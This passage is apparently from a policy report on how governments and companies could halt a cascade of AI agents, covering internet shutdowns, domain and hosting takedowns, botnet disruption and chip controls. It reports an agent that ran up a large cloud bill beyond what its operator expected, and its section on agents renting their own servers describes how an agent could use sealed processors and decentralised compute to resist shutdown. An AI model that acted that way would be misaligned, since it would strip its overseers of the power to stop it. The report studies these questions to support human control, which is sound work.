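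These are the opinions of four small groups about an invented crisis, which the researchers wrote to emphasise loss of control. The week between its two halves was scripted, so it does not measure how long attribution would take. The finding about incompatible responses is more robust because it follows from the options themselves. In a real cascade, officials might wait to learn whether they faced an attack or an accident, which would add to the delay.

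### How Iran cut itself off

Governments routinely shut down parts of the internet. The campaign group Access Now counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record, according to the phone company Vodafone. Iran's shutdowns have been among the most severe, and network measurements show how they worked.

Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through two gateways. The state telecom company TIC runs the larger one, and the other began as a university and research network. During the war with Israel in June 2025, the authorities blocked traffic nationwide without withdrawing any routes. They did the same on a larger scale in January 2026, during mass protests.

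Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, reconstructed that shutdown using traffic data from the monitoring company Kentik. At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, TIC began to withdraw routes for IPv6, the newer form of internet address, which carried less than 1% of traffic into Iran. The rest of the traffic started to fall at 16:30 and had nearly stopped by 18:45. About 98% of the routes for IPv4, the older and more common form of address, stayed in place, but filters at the edge of the network were blocking the traffic.

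Iran's method gave the authorities finer control than Egypt had in January 2011, when it withdrew its routes and became completely unreachable. Iran could keep approved users and services online while blocking everyone else, a practice called whitelisting.

Traffic took two and a quarter hours to fall, but the full delay was longer because the first withdrawals came almost five hours before the fall. Filterwatch (2026), a project that monitors internet controls in Iran, describes "a calculated operation signaled hours in advance". The next shutdown was faster at first. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes, most traffic stopped at about 07:06 UTC and some of the remainder at 11:47. By then Iran had used its filters nationwide twice.

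That second blackout lasted 88 days. Ohlsen reports that traffic was back to 40% of its earlier level on 27 May and later settled at about 59%.

### Shutdowns elsewhere

Other governments have acted quickly too, mostly around events with a fixed date. Cloudflare's traffic data cover the following cases.

| Country and date | Occasion | Effect | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 29 October 2025 | Election-day protests | Traffic down more than 90% | About 26 hours |
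| Uganda, 13 January 2026 | Coming election | Near-complete loss at the set hour | Four days to partial restoration |
| Republic of Congo, 15 March 2026 | Election | Traffic near zero, with no official explanation | About 60 hours |
| Sudan, April 2026 | School exams | Ten separate shutdowns | About 3.5 hours each |

Uganda is the clearest example of the procedure. The communications regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access at 6 p.m. on 13 January, and traffic disappeared on schedule. At the country's main exchange point, domestic traffic fell from about 72 billion bits per second to 1 billion. The authorities had dismissed talk of a shutdown as false as late as 5 January.

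Operators that had prepared for an order could therefore cut off a whole country within minutes to a few hours. Election and exam dates are known weeks ahead, so these cases do not show how long a response to a surprise would take. A shutdown would also be slower in some countries. The United States has no pair of gateways like Iran's, so an order there would have to reach many more companies.

A national shutdown also has limited effect on a cascade that crosses borders. It separates agents inside the country from those outside, but the agents in each group can still interact wherever local networks still work. Iran has spent years building a domestic network so that services can continue when the country is cut off. To stop traffic between agents inside the country, a government has to disrupt its domestic network too, as Iran did for a time in January.

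### What stayed connected in Iran

Less than 1% of normal traffic continued during the second Iranian blackout, and much of it came from people and organisations on the whitelist. Some had "white SIM cards", mobile lines exempt from the filters. Others used access that was shared or sold by people who had it, and Madory reports that the government cracked down on this sharing in March.

A whitelist that keeps hospitals, banks and emergency services online makes a shutdown less harmful. It also lets any agents in those organisations keep working. A government would have to compile the list before the crisis.

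Satellite terminals were outside the system. The satellite internet service Starlink has worked in Iran without a licence since 2022, although the authorities have jammed it in some cities. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister said that if its use became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. In *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, Digital Impact Lab (2026) interprets this statement mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

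Some payments may also have continued during the second blackout. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) describes a measure of Bitcoin activity that fell to about 20% of its usual level near the start of the blackout and later rose above 75%, while general traffic stayed under 1%. The data do not establish whether ordinary households could reach their wallets. Still, a transaction uses little data, so cutting traffic by 99% does not necessarily reduce what agents can do by 99%.

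### What the cost estimates measure

The most widely quoted cost figures come from Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for getting round internet blocks. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports Top10VPN's estimates that shutdowns in January cost Iran 37.4 million dollars a day and Uganda 16 million in total, or 3.8 million a day.

Top10VPN's annual reports have relied on a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks, which builds on a method that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published in 2016. In outline, the method multiplies four quantities:

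daily economic output × share that depends on the internet × share of the country affected × number of days

Some versions add a percentage for knock-on losses. If a country produces 1 billion dollars a day and 5% of that comes from the internet, a complete two-day shutdown would cost 100 million dollars, not counting knock-on losses.

The second quantity, the share of output that depends on the internet, is the least reliable. Few countries measure it, so analysts often have to borrow a figure from elsewhere or use an old one. Official statistics also miss much informal work. In Iran, many women had founded or worked for small online businesses before the war, and Kaviani's report for Radio Free Europe, *Žene snose najveći teret blokade interneta u Iranu*, found that women bore the heaviest burden of the blackout.

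The method also treats every hour alike. Uganda's total is the daily rate applied to 101 hours. But customers can postpone many purchases for an afternoon, while a small company may not survive a third month offline. At the January rate, a one-hour national shutdown in Iran would cost about 1.6 million dollars, less than two cents per person. This figure leaves out everything without a market price, such as a missed warning or a call for help that does not connect.

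War makes the figures even harder to interpret. Iran's second blackout began on the same day as the airstrikes, and no formula of this kind can separate the damage caused by one from the damage caused by the other. The estimates are useful for roughly comparing the scale of shutdowns, but they are a poor guide to what a brief shutdown would cost in a country whose payments, deliveries and hospitals all depend on the internet.

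### Legal powers

In the United States, the main emergency power to shut down networks is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The president may close radio stations, and devices that emit radio waves, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. Closing wired facilities requires a proclaimed war or threat of war involving the United States. A cascade of shopping or trading agents might count as a national emergency but would hardly count as a war, so the president would have a stronger case for shutting down mobile networks than wired home connections. No president is known to have used the section against the internet, and courts have not settled how far it reaches.

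Federal officials also have a 2006 procedure, SOP 303, for shutting down mobile service in a limited area. It was written after the 2005 London bombings raised fears that attackers would set off bombs by phone, and most of its text is secret.

India has much more practice with shutdowns. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reported that it ranked second in the world for them and that the authorities had recently cut off internet access in parts of Delhi during a protest. Under rules issued in 2024, the top home affairs official of the national government or of a state can suspend service in a public emergency or for public safety. The order must give reasons and name the area, and it can last no more than 15 days. A review committee must examine it within five days. In urgent cases a less senior official may sign the order, subject to confirmation within 24 hours. India's Supreme Court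 ruled in 2020 that indefinite suspensions are unlawful and that the government must publish its orders. Many orders cover only mobile data, so an agent on a fixed home line would stay connected.

In the United Kingdom, section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety, public health or national security. Unlike the American rule for wired networks, this power does not require a war.

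Operators may examine a shutdown order before they carry it out. Vodafone's policy statement *network shutdowns* requires a senior lawyer at the local operating company to check every demand against national law. The company interprets demands as narrowly as the law allows and asks officials to clarify or change any that seem too broad. These checks protect customers from unlawful shutdowns, but they add to the delay unless the government and the operators have agreed on the wording of orders beforehand.

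## Domain names and rented servers

Companies that manage domain names or rent out servers can act against a single customer, often within minutes of deciding to, whereas shutting down a network cuts off everyone who uses it. Their measures could therefore be far more selective if the agents in a cascade depend on a name or server that somebody can identify.

### Where a lookup can be stopped

Suppose the shop with the spare part is at example.com. The resolver queries the DNS root, then the directory for .com, and finally the shop's own name servers, which return the numerical address.

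The registry runs the directory for one domain ending, such as .com. The registrar is the company that sold the shop its name and manages its entry in the directory. Some people use a public resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's, instead of their ISP's.

| Who acts | What it can do | Who can no longer find the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver operator | Refuse to answer, or return a different address | Users of that resolver |
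| Registrar | Suspend the name, or transfer it to someone else | Everyone |
| Registry | Remove the name from the directory, or transfer it | Everyone, even if the registrar does not cooperate |

About 21% of users worldwide rely on public resolvers, according to *SAC127* (Aaron, 2026), a presentation for the security committee of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names. In a typical country, an order addressed only to ISPs would therefore miss about a fifth of users. Suspending the name at the registrar or registry affects everyone, but with a lag, because resolvers keep using stored answers until they expire. That takes from a minute to two days, depending on the settings.

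None of these companies can use the DNS to block one page without blocking the whole domain. The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) explains that a lookup contains only the domain name, and that the browser requests the page later. If thousands of businesses share a domain, blocking it blocks all of them.

### One name against WannaCry

A court or registrar can also hand a domain name to defenders, who point it at a sinkhole. The effect depends on how the software behaves when it connects to it.

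WannaCry, a malicious program that encrypted computers' files and demanded a ransom, began spreading from computer to computer at about 8 a.m. UTC on 12 May 2017. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the British researcher Marcus Hutchins describes how he came home at about 1:30 p.m. UTC that day, obtained a copy of the program and noticed that it tried to contact a domain name nobody owned. He registered the name at once, as a routine step in tracking malware.

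That registration stopped WannaCry, although Hutchins did not find this out until the evening. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to connect to the domain, and it quit if the connection succeeded. Hutchins thinks its developers meant this to detect researchers' laboratory systems, some of which answer every lookup. Every copy used the same name, so one registration worked around the world.

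The sinkhole did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it worked only against the version that used the sinkholed domain. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered a different domain used by a new version, and that about one machine a second was trying to reach that domain.

If a company had blocked the original name on its DNS resolver, WannaCry's connection would have failed and the malware would have encrypted the company's files. Before removing a service that software depends on, defenders need to know what the software does without it.

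### Fifty thousand names a day

Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, was much harder to stop. Its early versions generated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could compute the same list in advance and needed to register only a few of the names.

Researchers could also compute the list of domain names, so they began to register the names first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one small organisation, Support Intelligence, at first paid for about 500 names a day itself. Microsoft, ICANN, registries and security companies then formed a working group, and the registries blocked the names directly.

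The author responded in February 2009 with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 top-level domains, most of them run by different countries. The group had less than three weeks to recruit those countries' registries, and some refused to block anything without a court order. Missing one name in a thousand would have left 50 names unblocked every day, compared with one every four days when the daily list had 250 names. Piscitello concludes that the method "does not scale".

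The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review based on interviews with 15 members, found near-unanimous agreement that the working group had kept the worm's author from taking control of the botnet. But the author updated nearly a million computers despite the domain blocking, and the new version could also pass files directly between infected machines. Millions of computers remained infected, which the members considered their biggest failure.

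### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Some botnets barely use domain names. Machines infected with Sality, which dates from 2003, passed commands directly to one another. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation in late summer 2026 in which authorities in four countries acted against the domains Sality used, while the security company CrowdStrike attacked the links between the machines.

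Each infected machine kept a list of others it could contact and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure*, the machines accepted any newcomer that answered correctly, without checking its identity. CrowdStrike used this to put false entries in the lists until the machines lost contact with one another. The Record reports that this separated more than 15,000 computers, and that a CrowdStrike researcher called it the most complex takedown the company had ever done.

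If a botnet can receive orders in several ways, defenders have to cut them all at once, or its operators can use one to repair the rest. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes an operation on 26 May 2026 that cut four channels at the same time. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports that in May 2025 a US court order let the company seize or block about 2,300 domains behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords. SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt* later reported that Lumma was back.

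Defenders prepared each of these operations for a long time and chose its date, so the operations provide little evidence of how quickly a seizure could follow an unexpected incident. WannaCry is better evidence of how quickly defenders can act, but the defender in that case didn't need a court order because the domain name was for sale.

### The names that agents share

If an agent runs on a home computer, only makes outgoing requests and owns no domain name, a registrar has nothing of the agent's to suspend. Suspending an online shop's domain name would stop the agent from buying there, but it would also close the shop to its other customers.

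A cascade may still run through a domain name that many agents use. The name could belong to a server that distributes updates, a tool that supplies prices, or a site where agents exchange messages, such as the social network Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. If a false price on one feed sets off thousands of purchases, suspending the feed's domain name could cut most of the agents involved off from it without anyone having to find them.

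The effect would depend on what the agents use the name for. If they lose the message site, they can no longer provoke one another there. Losing the update server leaves them running the version they have, which helps only if a bad update is still spreading. Without the price feed, one agent might stop, another might carry on with the last price it received, and a third might search for a replacement. The outcome is hard to predict without testing because an agent's response to an error depends on its model's output, whereas WannaCry followed a fixed rule.

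The operator of the shared service can usually act more precisely, such as by correcting the price, so suspending the domain name is mainly useful when the operator cannot be reached or refuses to help.

### Blocking by mistake in Italy

In Italy, fast blocking with little review has cut off legitimate sites. Under the country's Piracy Shield system, copyright owners submit the domain names and IP addresses of illegal football streams, and ISPs must block them within 30 minutes. In October 2024 the system blocked Google Drive, which millions of Italians use. According to Domain Name Wire's *Report urges caution on governments' use of DNS blocking* (2025), it has also blocked many other legitimate sites.

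A speaker in ICANN's *SSAC Lightning Talks* (2026) objected that private companies decide what to block without independent review, and that the list is secret, so the owner of a blocked site may not know why visitors have stopped coming. The law also applies to resolvers outside Italy. According to the same speaker, Italy's regulator considers the system very effective because it has blocked so many names and addresses. The number of blocks doesn't measure how many people stopped watching illegal streams.

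Half an hour is fast for a court but slow for a cascade that develops in minutes. Blocking names faster would leave even less time to notice that one of them belongs to a storage service. People can draw up a list in advance of essential services that nobody may block without further checks, which would have prevented the Google Drive error.

Suspending a domain name at the registry can do wider damage because it affects every country. Registry operators interviewed by the rights group ARTICLE 19 said suspension should be a last resort, according to CircleID's *DNS Censorship Report Warns of Rising Domain Suspensions*.

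### Listing agents in the DNS

Agents may come to own names after all. An agent hiring another needs to find it, learn what it can do and check that it is genuine. Agents on one company's platform can find each other there, but there is no common directory across platforms.

Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, propose using the DNS to find agents. They work for Verisign, which runs the .com registry and would gain from the idea. Each agent offering a service would have a domain name. Looking up that name would return the agent's address, a list of its abilities, the protocol it uses and a fingerprint of its security certificate.

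The paper tests whether all this fits in one DNS message. Few such agents exist yet, so the researchers measured similar data: 119,757 addresses of existing web services, and the source code of 62,739 listed servers that offer tools to AI models. Their deliberately generous estimate allows 609 bytes for the description, 296 for a signature, 35 for the certificate fingerprint and 86 for the packaging. The total is 1,026 bytes, below the recommended limit of 1,232. This shows that the format is feasible, but not that agents' operators would use it.

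If they did, registries and registrars would gain a new way to control agents. Removing an agent's entry would keep new customers from finding it, and changing the fingerprint would make careful customers refuse to connect. One registry could do either to thousands of listed agents at once. Stored answers would delay the effect, as they do for any other name.

A rival design aims to remove that delay. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond DNS* that DNS updates take minutes to hours, which is too slow for agents. Their NANDA index would hold a small record for each agent, pointing to a signed description that the agent's publisher can change at any time. One goal is to revoke an agent's credentials in under a second, partly by issuing credentials that last less than five minutes. But another agent that checks only the expiry time could go on trusting the revoked agent for several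 minutes.

In NANDA, two agents that have found each other do not need the index again until their session expires. Removing an agent from the index would therefore slow recruitment to a cascade more than it would interrupt current participants. Neither directory would affect an agent that only makes outgoing requests, unless shops and other services began to turn away unlisted agents.

In Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues for something similar. Ball wants every agent to have a lasting identifier that leads to a responsible person or marks the agent as having none. Services could then refuse agents known for crime. Ball says that almost nobody is working on the design and that it has to leave room for anonymous speech. Whoever could remove an agent from a registry of these identifiers could also shut a lawful business out of much of the economy, so the rules for appeals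 would matter as much as the speed of removal.

### What a hosting provider can do

If an agent runs on a rented server, the hosting provider can stop the agent itself. The provider can switch off the virtual machine (the share of a physical computer that the customer rents), close the customer's account, or block the machine's network traffic and leave it running so that investigators can examine it. Each of these takes seconds or minutes once someone decides to do it.

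A hosting company can identify customers who run OpenClaw more easily than an ISP can, at least for some products. The trade news site webhosting.today describes hosts that sell OpenClaw ready to install with one click, including HostGator, Bluehost and Hostinger, from about four dollars a month. Such a host has a list of the customers who chose that product, but not of those who rented a plain server and installed OpenClaw themselves, which the site calls the most common arrangement.

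A host also has commercial reasons to hesitate before suspending a server. It sells the agent as a product, and a wrongly suspended customer may leave or sue. Most contracts let a host suspend a server that attacks others, but an agent that buys too many spare parts may not break any of their terms.

### Hetzner and the Solana validators

Hosts sometimes act against a whole class of software. Hetzner, a large German provider, said in August 2022 that its terms prohibited anything related to cryptocurrency mining, and that this included newer blockchains that need no mining. On 2 November it blocked servers that ran validators for the Solana blockchain. About 1,000 validators went offline, which together had roughly a fifth of the network's voting weight.

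Hetzner's action shows that a provider can remove a thousand customers' machines at once, without a court order, if its contract allows this. But one provider's reach is limited. Solana kept running on the other validators, and many of the operators who lost their servers moved to other hosts.

Solana validators were easy to identify because they publish their addresses to find one another, which agents do not do. But three Chinese cloud companies host about half of the exposed OpenClaw installations that scanners can see, so if they acted together, they could reach a larger share of the visible agents than Hetzner reached of Solana.

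### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

Chinese regulators did restrict OpenClaw in a different way in March 2026. They limited its use in government agencies and state enterprises because of security concerns, webhosting.today reports. These organisations can inspect their own computers and discipline staff who ignore the rule.

The March restrictions were not a general ban, and cloud companies kept selling the software. That month, Tencent launched a management platform for OpenClaw that more than 200 organisations had tested, including some in government and finance. Tencent also connected OpenClaw to WeChat, China's main messaging app. A state that wanted to stop a cascade could order its cloud companies to suspend these products. Chinese companies would probably comply quickly, though the March restrictions did not test this.

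### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (November 2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, explains why other networks cannot simply refuse these hosts' traffic.

Every network on the internet has a number. If ISPs block everything from a bulletproof host's network, the host can apply to a registry for a new number, receive it within two to five business days and move its addresses there. Many such hosts also rent servers from ordinary companies and spread their customers over several networks, so each network is mostly lawful and blocking all of it would cut off lawful customers too.

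CISA therefore recommends blocking individual addresses or ranges known to be malicious, with regular reviews and a quick way to correct mistakes. It also suggests that providers verify their customers' identities, for instance through identity documents, a one-cent payment from a bank account, or a code the customer has to send back. Ball makes a similar point about agents and thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

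The two to five days matter a great deal in a campaign against criminals that lasts for months, but a block would outlast a cascade that is over in an hour. Lawful customers would also be harmed for less time, though a clinic or shop on the same network would still lose service without warning. Identity checks have no effect during the cascade, but they let a host reach the person responsible, who may be able to stop an agent without a block.

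### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, failed by accident and showed how far the damage from one provider can spread. Two automatic programs that maintained DNS records for a database service in northern Virginia interfered with each other and left the service's name without any address, so other systems could not find the database even though it was still running.

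Amazon restored the name in under three hours, but other AWS services that relied on the database took much longer to recover, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. The failure at the Virginia data centres caused problems for Snapchat, Roblox, Signal, British banks and the UK tax authority's website.

According to Amazon's account of the outage, virtual machines that were already running also stayed healthy, although customers could not start new ones for hours. An agent on one of those machines would have kept running unless it needed the database or another affected service. An outage of this kind would therefore have been a poor and expensive way to stop agents. Suspending selected machines would have stopped the agents on them without affecting the database.

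### Agents that rent their own servers

Every measure in this section so far works only if a provider can switch off the machine or a person behind the agent can be forced to do so. An agent that rents its own computing power and can move between providers might escape both kinds of shutdown.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that this is becoming possible. They use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how well a system resists being stopped by any one party. An agent on an ordinary cloud service has little of it, however clever it is, because the cloud company can end the contract. An agent protected by several technologies at once has much more.

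An agent can keep the keys to its money in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can also rent computers from thousands of independent people through a blockchain marketplace, so that it doesn't depend on one company for computing. Programs on the blockchain arrange the payments. Hu and Rong's strongest example is Spore.fun, where agents issue their own digital tokens and can create new agents, and where even the developers cannot read an agent's keys or terminate it.

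A sealed processor still needs power, and its owner can end the copy running on it by turning it off. The agent then survives only if another machine has, or can get, its keys, memory and model, and will run them. Hu and Rong argue only that no single person can stop every copy, which leaves open whether many people acting together could. The seal is also imperfect, since researchers showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to certain servers could extract secrets sealed inside them.

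Truth Terminal, another of their cases, was an agent that posted on the social network X and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It was less protected because X could have suspended its account at any time.

### The hosting bill as a limit

Ball considers agents without owners inevitable but points to a constraint that most software doesn't face. Running a large model takes a lot of computation, so each copy of the agent has to keep finding computers and paying for them. Ball considers this the only limit on copying inherent in AI itself. Agents might earn the money through crime or by doing small jobs online, where competition would push pay down to subsistence level. Ball is unsure how many could support themselves.

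The two positions are compatible, because an agent that nobody can switch off can still run out of money. Hu and Rong ask who has the power to stop an agent, while Ball asks what the agent has to do to keep running.

How soon the money runs out depends on the number of copies. If a machine able to run the model costs two dollars an hour, a grant of 50,000 dollars, the sum Truth Terminal received, would run one copy for 25,000 hours, or almost three years, and a thousand copies for 25 hours. The rental cost therefore limits how widely an agent spreads far more than how long a single copy lasts. It would hardly affect a cascade, since ten minutes would cost each copy about 33 cents.

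The bill limits an agent even less when the agent calls its model over an API and needs only a cheap server of its own. According to webhosting.today, a small server for OpenClaw costs about four euros a month, while moderate use of a commercial model adds 20 to 60 dollars. Such an agent can easily move to a new host, but it still depends on the AI company, which can close its account.

Bills also arrive late. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent whose operator gave it access to an AWS account and asked it to map a hobbyists' network. The agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 for rented equipment before the operator shut it down after 24 hours. A preset spending limit would have stopped it sooner, and prepaid accounts have one built in.

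Agents have already held money, issued tokens and rented servers with their operators' credentials. Hu and Rong give examples of systems that people built to resist shutdown, but none includes a determined attempt to shut one down. No known agent has paid for its own computing over a long period while hosts and authorities tried to stop it. Ball notes that even the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not look for other computers to run on. The claims that agents could find other computers and keep running, and that nobody could stop them, are still predictions.

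## Chips and computer hardware

An agent that moves between hosts still needs a machine that can run its model. The amount of memory the model needs mostly determines whether the agent can use a gaming computer or needs a data-centre server, and how much limits on chips could affect it.

### How much memory a model takes

The processor has to read the weights again and again, so they need to sit in fast memory. Their size in bytes is

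number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because a byte has eight bits. People who run models at home often round each parameter to 4 bits, which costs a little accuracy. A model with 27 billion parameters then takes 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB, and fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. At 16 bits it would take 54 GB and would not fit. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 500 GB even at 4 bits, as much as 21 of those cards can hold.

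The model also needs memory for its context, which includes its instructions, the pages it has fetched and the results of earlier steps. For each token (a word or part of one), the model stores a set of numbers in each layer. If it has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer at 16 bits each, it needs about 0.26 MB per token, or 8.4 GB for a context of 32,000 tokens. Together with the 27-billion-parameter model, that makes about 22 GB, which only just fits. A context of 100,000 tokens would take 26 GB on its own. Many newer models store less per token, but agents fill their context quickly because every page they open goes into it.

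These figures are not a hard limit, because a computer can keep some of the weights in its ordinary memory, though the model then runs more slowly. Enthusiasts have run trillion-parameter models at home by linking several expensive desktop computers. A standard data-centre server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 GB and can hold such a model by itself.

The smaller size is enough for a lot of agent work. In early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B solved about 72% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix by editing code. Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved about 77%. The problems are short and well specified, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle a week of unattended work, but most of the problems are harder than a task like buying a spare part.

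### Few factories, many buyers

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that goes into data-centre chips. China is building up its own production, led by Huawei, but its factories are still behind TSMC's.

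A handful of governments can therefore restrict new supply at its source. Gaming cards come from some of the same designers and factories, but shops sell them to millions of buyers, and nobody keeps a full list of who has them.

### Export controls

The United States restricts supply mainly through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries or companies. BIS also applies these controls to chips made abroad with American technology, which is how the rules cover chips from Taiwan.

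Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The controls have loosened in some places and tightened in others. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 possible, subject to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement also covers the overseas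 offices of companies headquartered in China.

Most home hardware falls outside these rules. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes a 2023 BIS exemption for consumer chips, although exports of the fastest gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, to China remained restricted.

### The November rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent them in another country. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting round the export controls this way, and it took effect on the 19th.

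Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant if its combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a single unit. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

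The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A Chinese AI company training a large model could easily need more than that. Someone who rents one server for an agent needs far less, wherever they live. The penalty is also indirect, because the data centre could lose its future supply of chips, but the rule does not give BIS a way to disconnect the customer.

BIS fears that some advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand would be passed on, so the same rule requires licences for these exports unless the buyer is US-owned. It also formally ends most of a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights. The weight controls exempted published weights, so they would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

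### If sales stopped tomorrow

Export controls affect future chip sales but don't take away the chips that agents already run on. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted nearly 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. If people keep a card for five years and sales stay level, about 175 million are in use at any time.

If all sales stopped worldwide, owners would retire about 3 million cards in the first month, leaving more than 98% of the installed base. After a year, 80% would remain. Halving the number would take two and a half years, and probably longer in practice, because people who can't buy a new card keep the old one. Most of these cards have less than 24 GB of memory and will never run an agent, but the proportions would be similar for those that can.

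Data-centre chips turn over faster because the market is growing so quickly. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors within a year, compared with 4 million of the previous generation over its whole life. (Most Blackwell chips contain two processors, which Huang counted separately.) A halt in sales would make a large difference to data centres within a year, but mostly by preventing new ones from opening, since existing ones would keep running.

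### A ceiling on the number of agents

Tighter supply could still limit how far a population of agents grows. Suppose 100,000 machines run agents, the number doubles every month, and about 10 million other suitable machines are idle. The agents would fill all of them in less than seven months. After that, their number could grow only as fast as people added hardware, and a government that controlled hardware sales could partly control that rate. The limit would be tightest for agents that need trillion-parameter models, because they depend on data-centre chips, which are scarce, expensive and easier to trace than gaming cards.

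But the number of chips does not determine the number of agents. One chip can serve several agents, since each spends much of its time waiting for pages to load. Models also improve, and if a 27-billion-parameter model can eventually do what a trillion-parameter model does now, the gaming cards people already own will run much more capable agents. The argument that chips limit the number of agents is therefore strongest for the largest models and over a few years, and it has little bearing on a cascade that ends within an hour.

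### Finding out where a chip is

A measure that acts on chips already in use could be much faster. Location verification, the idea closest to becoming law, lets a manufacturer or regulator check that a chip is in the country it was sold to.

In the ping-based version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long this takes. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so

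greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server's message in 10 milliseconds, it is within about 1,000 km of that server. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because congestion also delays messages. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

Some of this technology already exists. Google uses similar systems to track its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It could show which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

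The most thorough assessment of location verification for AI chips is *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen consider it indisputable that smugglers are getting AI chips into China. They favour a central ping-based system, with inspectors following up suspicious results, and think it would be affordable though not cheap. They also warn that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention, and expect it to produce leads rather than stop smuggling by itself.

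Knowing a chip's location would not help much to slow a cascade. A home agent's chip is where its owner says it is, and the reply to a location check does not show what the chip is computing.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. It was not law in early December 2026. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and members of Congress have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

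Huizenga (2026) proposed a detailed version in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Pings would qualify, as would regular inspections or declarations from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for.

This version covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. It does not direct the department to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, or to require anything that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). The scheme would not cover an agent running on a gaming card in any country. If an agent ran on a data-centre chip in Berlin, the US government could perhaps locate the chip but not stop it.

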